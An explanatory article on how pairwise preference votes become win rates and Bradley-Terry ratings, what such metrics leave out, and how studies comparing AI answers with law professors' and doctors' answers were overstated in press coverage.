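# Preference metrics for judging AI answers, and how headlines overstate what they measured

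## How a preference becomes a percentage, a score or a rank

A preference metric is based on which of two answers judges like better. The judge may be a member of the public, an expert, a user of the product or another AI model. Companies use these metrics to compare chatbots and to announce new ones, and researchers use them to compare AI answers with the work of doctors, lawyers and writers. The public usually sees the result as a percentage, a score on a scale similar to chess ratings, or a rank.

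Preference is one of several ways to measure whether an answer is good. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot why summers are warmer than winters. A correctness measure checks the reply against an answer key, which here would require the tilt of the Earth's axis and reject distance from the Sun as the cause. An outcome measure records what happens after someone uses the answer, such as whether the pupil can explain the seasons in a test a week later. A preference metric records that a judge liked this reply better than another one. These measures will often agree, because judges tend to like answers that are right and useful. But a judge who has forgotten the astronomy may like a friendly, well-organised reply that blames the distance from the Sun.

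### From one vote to a win rate

A pairwise comparison is a single trial in which a judge sees two answers to the same question and picks one. Suppose two AI models, A and B, each answer the question of how to get red wine out of a wool rug. The judge reads the replies side by side and picks A's. The comparison is blind if the judge doesn't know which model wrote which reply. Many studies also let the judge call a tie. The record of the trial is one line with the question, the two models and the winner. It doesn't include the judge's reason, which might have been that A's reply warned against hot water or that B's opening sentence was irritating.

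Suppose judges make 200 such comparisons. A wins 110, B wins 70, and 20 end in ties. A's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against stated opponents, is 110/200, or 55%. B's is 35%. A could score 55% against B and 20% against a stronger model, so a win rate quoted without the opponent means very little.

### Why evaluators ask for comparisons

Unlike a multiple-choice exam, a request for a wedding toast has no answer key. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chatbot Arena* that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish and sometimes unattainable. Their paper described the public site of that name (now Arena), where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. They asked for votes instead of grades because they could not expect so many users to apply the same grading standard. Two people who like an answer equally might give it three and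 four out of five, but they don't need a shared scale to say which of two answers is better.

There is good evidence that people judge more consistently when they compare things than when they grade them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts mark 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also choose between pairs of them. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with marks. The experts made far more comparisons than marks (45,900 against 3,750), but agreement was still higher with comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) also found that annotators agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than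 when they marked errors in one translation at a time. The ranking of the translation systems was stable under every method, so comparison improved agreement and efficiency more than it changed the conclusion.

Comparisons are also more stable over time than absolute judgments. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026) studied 1.26 million blind votes cast on Arena between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. During 2024, the share of votes declaring both answers bad rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

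Comparisons may not have this advantage with every kind of judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested AI models as judges and found comparisons easier to distort than scores. Superficial features that the judging model favoured could flip its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared two answers, against 9% when it scored each answer separately.

### The Bradley-Terry model

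A win rate is enough to compare two competitors. But fifty competitors form 1,225 pairs, and evaluators can rarely collect many votes on each. Competitors also face different opponents, and a 60% win rate against weak opponents is a worse result than 60% against strong ones. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor one number for its strength. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

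In its simplest form, A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in 3/(3+1), or 75%, of comparisons. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 300 and 100 give the same prediction. To get numbers that look like chess ratings, take the base-10 logarithm of each strength, multiply by 400 and add 1,000. If R_A and R_B are the resulting ratings, the same rule becomes:

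P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Arena multiplies its fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it calls "a purely cosmetic transformation". Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1,400 has no meaning by itself.

If A leads by 10 points, the exponent is −10/400, or −0.025. Ten to that power is 0.944, and 1/(1 + 0.944) is 0.514, so A should win about 51% of the time. A 50-point lead gives 1/1.750, or about 57%, and a 191-point lead gives 1/1.333, or 75%, which is the three-to-one case again.

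Small gaps also take many votes to establish. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that an evaluator needs 617 decisive comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, using a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. The last column below extends their calculation to the three gaps.

| Gap in points | Predicted win rate of the higher-rated competitor | Decisive comparisons needed |
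|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | about 7,500 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 300 |
| 191 | 75.0% | 23 |

Even a long list of models can span a modest range of win rates. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by the research group that then ran the site, listed 16 models with ratings from 1217 down to 1016. Under the formula, that 201-point gap means the top model beats the bottom one about 76% of the time, so a visitor would prefer the bottom model's answer in roughly one comparison in four.

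The model can rank competitors that have never been compared directly. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, B wins 70 of 100 with C, and nobody has compared A with C. If C's strength is set at 1, B's strength is 70/30, or 2.33, because B beats C at odds of 70 to 30. A beats B at odds of 60 to 40, so A's strength is 1.5 times B's, or 3.5. The predicted chance that A beats C is then 3.5/4.5, or about 78%. On the chess-like scale, with C at 1000, B scores 1147 and A scores 1218.

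This works only if a chain of comparisons connects all the competitors. If judges compared A only with B, and C only with D, no calculation could put the four on one scale. It also assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to the next, which is sometimes false. Suppose someone runs 100 comparisons between A and C, and C wins 55 of them. Now A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Analysts fit the model by finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. When every pair has met equally often, the resulting order follows total wins, which are 110 for B, 105 for A and 85 for C. B therefore takes first place, about 12 points above A, and the fitted model predicts that A will win 48% of its comparisons with B, although A won 60 out of 100. No other ratings would remove the conflict, because the three pairs' results can vary independently and the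 model has only two gaps between ratings to set. With 50 competitors, it has 49 gaps to describe 1,225 pairs. Fang and colleagues treat this as a trade-off for keeping the model simple. The trade-off is worthwhile for many purposes, but first place in such a ranking does not guarantee that the leader beats every rival.

### What a vote leaves out

A more serious loss happens before anyone fits a model, because a vote records which answer a judge prefers but not by how much. Judges might compare A and B on 100 questions about medicines and prefer A's answer to 70 of them, each time because it is slightly clearer, and B's answer to the other 30, each time because A gave a dangerous dose. A's win rate is then 70%, which is a 147-point lead under the Bradley-Terry model. But if a slight gain in clarity counts as 1 unit and a dangerous dose as a loss of 10, A gains 70 units and loses 300. A comes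 out behind whenever a dangerous dose matters more than two and a third times as much as a slight gain in clarity, and almost everyone would say it does.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training procedure based only on which answer won can always select the model its developer would most prefer, because the data do not show how much a win on one question matters relative to a win on another. They argue that even a near-unanimous choice does not imply a large difference in value. Nearly everyone will choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and nearly everyone will choose accurate health information over dangerously wrong advice, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equal.

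As a remedy, they also asked five people how much they would pay for the better answer, across more than 25,000 pairs. A reply preferred over an error message received a normalised value of 6.34, while one that was merely more formal and informative than the alternative received 0.13. Nobody paid real money, so the figures show only what people said they would pay. The labellers reported that the extra question added only 6 to 10% to the time per item.

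Asking judges how strongly they prefer an answer does not always improve the result. *When Less Is More* (2025) reports that when an analyst ranks items by a simple counting method, the error in the recovered order shrinks exponentially faster with plain wins and losses than with graded choices. That result concerns only the order, though. Someone choosing a chatbot for a pharmacy needs to know how serious its mistakes are, and the strength of preference that plain votes discard is important for that question. A related theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, summarised in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), covers judges whose preferences depend on circumstances the analyst cannot see. If pairs are drawn evenly, the Bradley-Terry model then ranks alternatives by their average chance of winning, not by their expected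 value to the judges.

A ranking also leaves out the verdict that both answers are bad. Chen and colleagues describe a judge who rejects both answers if neither reaches an acceptable quality, and otherwise picks the better one. Ratings capture only the choice of the better answer. Adding 200 points to every model's rating leaves every prediction the same, so a ranking of excellent models and a ranking of poor ones can be identical. In 14 pairs of unchanged models that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Across the whole site, a typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. Ratings alone would not show this pattern, which Chen and colleagues attribute to rising standards.

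A judge can penalise a false statement only after noticing it, and the vote does not record whether the judge checked for errors. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites 2024 work by Hosking and colleagues in which human feedback gave too little weight to factual errors and favoured answers with an assertive tone. Votes are still indirect evidence of accuracy. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes of Arena's visitors agreed well with those of expert raters, and judges who know a subject do catch mistakes. The value of this evidence depends on what the judges knew and how carefully they read.

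### The case for win rate

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) defends win rate on principle, and its argument is strong within its limits. In the data it considers, a judge picks between two answers to the same question, each from a different source. Zhang and Ranganath argue that a fair score for a model should respect both preferences, so that a model scores higher for giving answers that judges like more, and prevalence, so that each answer counts according to how often it occurs. A brilliant reply that a model produces once in a thousand attempts should not be treated as typical of the model. They prove that only a form of win rate satisfies both conditions.

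The phrase "a form of" leaves the evaluator to choose the opponent and to decide whether to transform each probability of winning before averaging. But the result rules out some popular alternatives, such as checking how often a model ranks the preferred answer higher in a stored collection of answer pairs. As *Preference learning made easy* points out, the model might hardly ever write any of those answers itself, so its ranking of them is poor evidence about what users will see.

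The proof applies to evaluations that use only preference data. An evaluator who also has an answer key, or who can track what happened to the people who used the answers, has information the theorem doesn't consider. The proof therefore doesn't contradict Whitfill and Slocum. Win rate is the right thing to compute when votes are the only data, but the votes may still not be enough to identify the better model.

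### Five things every result depends on

The theorem also takes the conditions of the comparison as given, but in practice they vary a great deal. Any preference result depends on the judges, the questions, the rival answers, the judges' instructions and the rule for counting votes.

Judges' preferences differ, sometimes by more than the gaps between models. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. A model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second in the younger group to tenth in the older one. A model's rank within an age group typically differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, about twice the difference for ethnicity or politics.

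The choice of questions matters because a model can be good at writing letters and poor at answering tax questions. It also affects how often judges declare a tie. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that ties were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, which suggests that many ties are due more to the question than to the models being equally good. The French government runs its own comparison site, and the paper describing it, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that the site's rankings depend on which questions people ask and who chooses to take part.

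To test how the choice of rival answers affects rankings, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 models in turn as the single opponent for all the others, with AI models as judges. Changing the opponent altered the rankings about as much as changing the judge did. The strongest model was the worst opponent for ranking the others, because it beat all of them on roughly 500 of the 750 questions, and those questions gave no information about how the others compared.

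What judges are asked can change the result even when the judges, prompts and answers stay the same. Petrova and colleagues asked participants to compare each pair of conversations on several criteria. When asked which model was better overall, 10% called a tie, compared with 65% when asked which did better on trust, ethics and safety. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style.

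The last factor is the counting rule, which in practice mostly means how ties are treated. If a model wins 40 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 25, its win rate is 40%. Leaving out the ties raises that to 53%. Counting each tie as half a win, as LMSYS did and as Petrova and colleagues do, gives 52.5%. The share of comparisons the model did not lose, known as wins plus ties, is 65%. Ties are common enough for this to matter. They made up 30 to 40% of the votes in the three datasets behind *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, where leaving them out when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 1 to 3%.

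## Law professors who preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers

Votes are better evidence of quality when the judges know the subject. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had sixteen American professors of contract law compare short answers to students' questions without knowing who or what had written them. The professors chose an AI answer over a colleague's about three times in four.

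The study grew out of concern about an AI tutor's mistakes. Julian Nyarko, the Stanford law professor who led it, gave the tutor to contracts students in 2024. Staff had to monitor every exchange because the tutor was wrong "not that infrequently", Nyarko recalled in *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, a Stanford Law School podcast interview. By the summer of 2025, Nyarko wanted to know whether newer models could tutor students unsupervised. The experiment measured which answers professors would rather give to a student, which is a slightly different question.

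### How the comparison worked

The researchers invited all 60 professors who had taught from a particular contracts casebook in the previous four years. Sixteen of them, from 14 law schools, completed every stage. Each professor first wrote eight questions of the kind first-year students ask after class. The researchers chose 40 of these, ten in each of four categories: what a case or statute says, what a legal doctrine means, how the law applies to an invented situation, and why a rule exists. In one invented situation, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I REVOKE!" when the swimmers are halfway there.

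Each professor then answered ten questions that other professors had written. The paper reports 153 human answers. Two Google products, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model at the time. NotebookLM runs largely on the same model but draws on documents the user supplies, in this case the casebook.

In the last stage, the professors saw a question with two answers side by side and chose the one they would rather give to a student in office hours. The researchers asked them to consider clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but to go with their overall judgment. The professors could not declare a tie, and they never judged their own answers. They could also flag an answer as poor enough to hinder learning. In trial runs, a vote took about 45 seconds.

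The professors cast 2,918 votes. Some were between two AI answers, and neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many, but the abstract describes all 2,918 as comparisons between human and AI answers. The 75% figure comes only from votes between a human and an AI answer, so it is based on fewer than 2,918.

### The results

| | Win rate, human against AI | Average harm rate |
|---|---|---|
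| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.92% | 3.41% |
| NotebookLM | 74.75% | 3.64% |
| Both AI systems | 75.33% | 3.53% |
| Instructors, average | 24.67% | 12.06% |
| Instructors, lowest to highest | 2.96% to 51.15% | 1.00% to 39.75% |

Every judge chose the AI answers more often than the human ones. The lowest rate for any judge was 56%, and the median was 75.81%. Across question types, Gemini's win rate ranged from 74.24% for invented situations to 77.17% for questions about cases and statutes.

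The best instructor won 51.15% of comparisons with the two AI systems, which is effectively a draw. In Salinas and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model, that instructor ranked second, behind Gemini and ahead of NotebookLM. Access to the casebook did not seem to help NotebookLM, which won only about 40% of its comparisons with Gemini.

To get the harm rates, the researchers calculated the share of each answer's judges who flagged it, then averaged those shares. The resulting rate can be much lower than the share of answers that received a flag. If ten judges read each of 100 answers, and 35 of the answers got one flag each, the rate would be 3.5% even though 35% of the answers had been flagged. The gap between the AI systems and the professors is still large, and one weak instructor doesn't explain it. Without the instructor whose rate was 39.75%, the human average would fall only to about 10%,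 if every instructor counts equally.

These flags are the closest the study came to measuring accuracy, since a plainly wrong answer would hinder learning. But flagging was optional, and a judge could also flag an answer for being confusing.

### Three minutes and no research

Part of the AI advantage may come from the conditions the professors wrote under. The researchers expected each answer to take no more than three minutes, and they asked the professors to try to avoid research and not to spend significant time thinking. Writing a 90-word answer in three minutes means averaging 30 words a minute, including the time to decide what to say. The AI systems had a word limit but no comparable time limit.

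Salinas and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar subjects affected the results. Professors marked 14 of the 153 answers as ones they had to look up or that concerned a subject they didn't teach, and leaving those out barely changed the results. This check doesn't address the time limit, which applied to all 153 answers.

The restriction was deliberate and fairly realistic, since students who catch a professor after class do get a quick answer from memory. The comparison is useful for those students, but it is much less informative about who knows more contract law or what a professor could write in half an hour with the casebook open. The written format also prevented professors from asking what the student had misunderstood, as they could in a real conversation.

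### How much of the advantage was style?

The researchers tried to keep the answers similar in length. They looked at the sample answers that professors had submitted with their questions and told the AI systems to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, with up to 155 if the question needed it. But the professors wrote the competing answers later, and the paper doesn't report how long the compared answers were.

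To estimate how style affected the votes, Salinas and colleagues scored the answers on seven features that a computer can measure without understanding the law: length, structure, ease of reading, confidence of tone, legal references, markers of nuance, and teaching devices such as questions to the student. They then fitted a model that predicted votes from the differences in these features. Length was the strongest predictor. If one answer was a standard deviation longer than the other (on a logarithmic scale) and they were otherwise alike, the longer one had a predicted chance of winning of about 65%. Easier prose and more teaching devices were associated with fewer wins.

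The AI answers consistently won more often than these seven features predicted. This is good evidence that the professors were not simply choosing the longer answer, but weaker evidence that the rest of the advantage came from better legal content. The rest could also come from qualities the features miss, such as smooth phrasing and careful transitions, which a professor with three minutes has little time to polish.

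The adjustment could also understate the role of content, because an answer may be longer partly because it includes an important exception. Nyarko said in the interview with Stanford Law School that the AI answers seemed more complete and covered exceptions more often, while the professors tended to go straight to the point. A cleaner test would be to rewrite the professors' answers in the AI's style without changing the law in them, and then ask new judges to vote.

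### What agreement between the professors can show

Legal questions often have no answer key, so Salinas and colleagues looked for another sign that the votes reflected quality. They argued that if the professors tended to make the same choices, they were applying a shared professional standard and not just their private tastes. For each pairing of a Gemini answer with a human one, they calculated how often two professors agreed and compared this with the lowest agreement possible given how the votes split. Average agreement was about 77% on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% in the other two categories, generally well above the minimum.

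This test cannot fail, because agreement can never be below the lowest possible level. It also shows the most excess agreement when the judges are evenly split. Suppose ten judges split nine to one. Of the 45 possible pairs of judges, 36 agree, which is 80%. The paper's formula also gives a minimum of 80%, so there is no excess agreement. If the judges split five to five, 20 of the 45 pairs agree, or 44%, and the minimum is zero, so the excess is 44 percentage points.

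A better benchmark is how often judges would agree if they chose at random but with a shared lean towards AI answers. If each judge picks the AI answer 75% of the time, two judges will both pick it in 56.25% of cases and both reject it in 6.25%, so they will agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement of 65% or 68% is only a little higher, but the 77% on policy questions is clearly higher.

Other results in the paper are better evidence that the professors shared some idea of what a good answer looks like. Instructors' win rates against the AI systems ranged from 3% to 51%, a much wider spread than purely personal tastes would probably produce. Judges were also more likely to choose a human answer when the other judges had rated it highly.

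That common idea may not track correctness. Two judges can agree about a question with one right answer and both be wrong. All 16 professors had taught from the same casebook and may share its simplifications. They may also share a liking for thorough answers that beginners find hard to follow. Law professors also don't always agree closely about quality. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a study in which 17 American law professors marked one set of essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation between one professor's marks and those of the rest was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

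The researchers could have checked whether the answers to many of the questions were correct. The professors who wrote the questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having one clear answer or a narrow range of compatible answers. One of these is about how much a car dealer can recover from a buyer who backs out, and all the prices are given. Experts could have written a key for those 24 questions and counted the errors in the AI's and the professors' answers. Salinas and colleagues chose preferences because two opposing legal arguments can both be good, but that reason applies much better to the open questions than to these 24.

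In the interview, Nyarko gave an example of how plausible legal text can mislead. Nyarko's lab had an AI model draft a company charter, which looked fine to Nyarko, but a colleague who specialises in venture financing called it "total trash". This supports the decision to use contracts specialists as judges. It also suggests that even a law professor's quick favourable impression can't replace a check by someone looking for errors.

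### Why 2,918 votes are not 2,918 independent observations

A professor who likes detailed answers will probably like them in the next comparison too. Two hundred votes from one person therefore contain less information about professors in general than one vote from each of 200 people. Statisticians describe the loss with a number called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of votes per judge, and ρ measures how alike one judge's votes are, from 0 (no more alike than votes from different judges) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative.

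Suppose 2,400 of the votes compared a human answer with an AI one, with 150 from each judge, and ρ was 0.05. That ρ implies a standard deviation of about ten percentage points in how often individual judges chose AI, which is plausible given that the lowest rate was 56% and the median was 76%. The design effect is then 1 + 149 × 0.05, or 8.45, so the 2,400 votes carry about as much information as 284 independent votes. The margin of error around a 75% win rate grows from about 1.7 percentage points to about 5.

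Even this is probably optimistic, because the answers were repeated too. The 2,918 votes covered only 754 different pairs of answers, and just 16 people wrote the human answers. Salinas and colleagues allowed for repeated judges and pairs in their analysis of style, but their confidence intervals for win rates treat each vote as independent.

None of this puts the direction of the result in doubt. Even a 70% win rate would be a large advantage. If we count each judge only once, by which way they leaned, all 16 favoured AI. That would happen by chance about once in 65,000 times if professors were equally likely to lean either way. Similarly, only one of the 16 writers won more than half of their comparisons with the AI systems, and only barely.

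How well the result applies to other professors is less clear. The 16 judges were volunteers, and 38% taught at top-14 law schools, compared with 22% of the 60 professors the researchers invited. They were also more likely to have tenure and less likely to be women. The paper has exactly 16 authors from outside Stanford, at 14 institutions, and three of them wrote the casebook, which suggests that the judges were close to the project. Because the comparisons were blind, any such connection probably had little effect on individual votes, but a panel with no connection to the study would be a useful check.

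### Newer models and a substitute judge

The professors voted in August 2025, and newer models were available by the time the paper came out in May 2026. To include them, Salinas and colleagues had an AI model, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, judge 42,652 further comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, followed by ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every AI system ranked above the human instructors. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the gap between the strongest models and the instructors has continued to widen, though Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

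Before relying on Maverick, the researchers compared its choices with the professors'. They removed one professor at a time and checked how often that professor and Maverick each agreed with the majority of the rest. Maverick matched the majority as often as the most typical professor did.

This is encouraging, but the test was easier than it looks. The professors usually preferred the AI answer, so on pairs that included a human answer, a judge that could recognise AI writing and always chose it would also agree with the majority most of the time. Agreement on those pairs is also limited evidence that Maverick can tell which of two strong new models is better. Model judges have known biases, such as favouring longer answers, and they can be poor judges of legal work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave AI-written work in a Polish legal exam much higher marks than the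 official examiners did. Salinas and colleagues say they are reasonably confident in the broad pattern but less so in the order of models with similar scores. That seems right, though the claim of a widening gap still needs a test with human judges.

### From "prefer" to "outperform"

The paper's title accurately summarizes its main result. Its discussion says the findings are not "proof of improved student outcomes" or evidence about richer tutoring interactions. Stanford Law School's press release had a stronger title, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. "Outperforms" suggests a test of ability, but the professors had said which of two short texts they would rather give a student.

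The release was more careful than its title. It began with the professors' preferences and quoted Nyarko's warning that how best to use these tools to improve learning "is still an open question". But it also said the team had calibrated the AI answers to match the length and structure of the human ones. The researchers had actually given the AI systems a target length and told them to avoid bullet points. A second version, Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, added a summary saying that AI responses "meaningfully outperformed human answers".

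Reuters followed on June 2 with *AI "beats" law professors in Stanford tutoring study*. It said the study suggested that AI is capable of legal reasoning, and attributed to it the idea that students could get on-demand answers "with reliable results". The paper had said only that a "reasonably reliable" AI channel could, in principle, be available on demand. The study did not measure how often the answers were right, which is what "reliable" ordinarily means.

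The ABA Journal's headline, *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*, overstated the study's findings the most. Tutoring normally involves finding out what a student has misunderstood, answering follow-up questions and helping the student improve, and the study tested none of these. The article itself correctly described the professors' blind comparisons.

Other coverage changed different details. Above the Law (2026) named ChatGPT in its headline, although the professors had judged only Google's systems. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, wrote that "the machines won" and applied the 75% figure to all of the nearly 3,000 comparisons, as Stanford's release had. TaxProf Blog's *Law Professors Prefer AI Answers* (2026) gave the number of participants as 40, which was the number of questions. But it kept the word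 "prefer" in its title and included a caution that whether students would learn as well from AI answers was a separate question.

### Criticism and the missing test of learning

Education writer Wally Boston, in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*, accepts that the result is important but objects to broad readings of it, citing the small panel, the narrow task and the lack of evidence on learning. Boston also worries that AI tutors could make legal education more uniform. A model that reliably gives the profession's standard view may be excellent for clearing up confusion, but some of the best teaching comes from professors who reject that view. Pairwise comparisons can't detect this uniformity, because a judge who sees two answers at a time can't tell that every student in a class is getting the same one.

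Nyarko was also cautious in the interview, saying that the study's implications were modest because it covered only short answers to students' questions. Nyarko was fairly comfortable giving students AI for that purpose but would not suggest using it for homework. Nyarko expected the result to hold in many other areas of law, but noted that a colleague, Lisa Ouellette, had found that AI performed worse in intellectual property.

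Salinas and colleagues discuss several earlier studies that found AI unready to give legal analysis or advice to students. They attribute the difference in results partly to having asked for preferences without checking accuracy against a fixed standard, and partly to having compared AI with human professors. The findings can all be true, because an AI answer may fall short of an expert's standard and still be better than what a busy colleague writes in three minutes.

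Other studies of how AI affects learning have had mixed results. Salinas and colleagues cite a randomised physics trial in which an AI tutor outperformed active learning in class, and an experiment in which people who read AI summaries remembered slightly less than people who searched the web. Nyarko described another study in which students who had used AI on one problem gave up sooner on the next, when they no longer had it.

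The answers the professors preferred may not be the ones that help students learn most. Answers with more questions and step-by-step support won less often, although education researchers generally regard these as useful teaching methods. Nyarko's proposed next study would give an AI tutor to some classes and not to others, then compare how well the students perform.

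## Chatbot and doctors' replies to patients' questions

In medicine, researchers have begun to test what happens after people read the answers that judges prefer. Their studies measure which reply a judge prefers, whether the reply is accurate, what the patient or doctor decides, and what happens to the patient's health. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. Someone with chest pain may read an accurate reply that recommends going to hospital but stay at home anyway. A patient who does go may have only indigestion, so a sensible decision makes no difference to their health.

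The best-known of these studies, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), compared ChatGPT's replies with physicians' replies to questions on Reddit. Health professionals preferred ChatGPT's nearly four times in five. ChatGPT had been out for about three weeks when the researchers collected its replies, and it ran on GPT-3.5, which is long outdated. The result is therefore weak evidence about current chatbots, but later researchers have reused both the design and the Reddit replies.

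### How the Reddit study worked

The researchers drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a forum where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers with verified credentials reply. One asker had swallowed a toothpick, and another had splashed bleach in an eye. The researchers used a public forum because American privacy rules kept them from giving messages from real clinics to ChatGPT.

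The researchers entered each question into a fresh ChatGPT session and removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" from the replies. For each question, three judges from a team of five health professionals read the question and the two replies, which were shown in random order. They chose the better reply, with no option to call a tie, and rated both from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for empathy. This produced 585 judgments.

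| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgments preferring this side | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Average quality mark | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Replies of good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Replies of less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Average empathy mark | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic replies | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Average length in words | 211 | 52 |

ChatGPT's replies were four times as long as the physicians', and longer answers tend to do well in public voting too. Ayers and colleagues checked whether length mattered by looking only at the longer physician replies. ChatGPT won 71.4% of judgments when the physician had written more than the median number of words, and 62.0% when the physician's reply was among the longest quarter. So a good part of ChatGPT's lead was associated with length, or with the effort that a longer reply reflects. This check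 still didn't compare replies of similar length, because the longest quarter of physician replies began at about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168.

The judges also didn't always prefer the reply they had marked higher for quality. One runner had hit their head on a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The judges gave this reply a higher average quality mark than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's reply had scored far higher for empathy, and it also recommended a medical examination straight away, so either its tone or its caution may explain their choice. On a question about a lingering cough, ChatGPT had the higher average marks for both quality and empathy, but two of the three judges preferred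 the physician's reply.

Nobody checked the replies separately for errors or invented facts. The judges could consider accuracy in their quality marks, but those marks don't show how many mistakes a reply contained. The patients who asked the questions didn't judge the replies. All five judges were co-authors of the paper, and although they weren't told who had written each reply, they may have been able to guess from its length. Only five people made all 585 judgments, so, as in the study of law professors, the reported margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points is probably too small.

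### Volunteers on a forum as the comparison

The physicians in the study were volunteers replying to strangers, with no medical records to consult and no earlier relationship with the patient. Their replies were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to obtain. Ayers and colleagues described their reliance on forum exchanges as the study's main limitation. A doctor who answers a regular patient may write two lines because both already know the test results, and a study of Reddit can't show how ChatGPT would compare with that doctor.

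A study at NYU Langone Health came closer to this situation by using messages from the health system's own patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-generated messages to patients on par with clinicians*, 16 primary care physicians rated 334 AI drafts and 169 replies from health professionals without knowing how each was written. They rated the two sets about equally on information, completeness and whether they would use the draft or start again. The AI drafts did not have the large lead in quality that ChatGPT had in the Reddit study. The use of different human replies for comparison probably explains part of the difference, but the messages, judges and AI system also differed.

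Another study, *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, reports that physicians outperformed ChatGPT in answering real questions about drug treatment, even though ChatGPT's replies were again longer, with a median of 186 words against 77. But the evaluators correctly identified at least 98.6% of the AI replies as AI-written, so the comparison was not blind in practice, and any dislike of AI could have influenced their marks.

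Newer models still compare very well with replies on Reddit. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies in ten categories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received favourable ratings more than 90% of the time in nine of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in seven. The replies that Reddit had tagged as coming from physicians received unfavourable ratings at least 45% of the time in nine categories. These results reflect well on the models, but they also suggest that the forum replies were easy to outperform.

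The choice of comparison doesn't explain every AI win. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared chatbots' and experts' answers to common questions about weight-loss surgery. The chatbots' answers were more accurate and complete, and fewer were misleading or potentially harmful. Because the answers were marked for accuracy, this result is stronger evidence about routine questions than a preference would be. But the researchers chose general questions that they expected chatbots to handle, so it may not extend to a patient with an unusual complication.

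### "AI does better than doctors"

UC San Diego announced the Reddit study under the headline *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, which at least named the two qualities the judges had rated. A 2023 post on the medical blog Guts and Growth, *Answering Patient Questions*, made a broader claim, as its headline continued "AI Does Better Than Doctors". The judges had compared only text, including 195 short replies that doctors had written on a forum, with no examination or follow-up.

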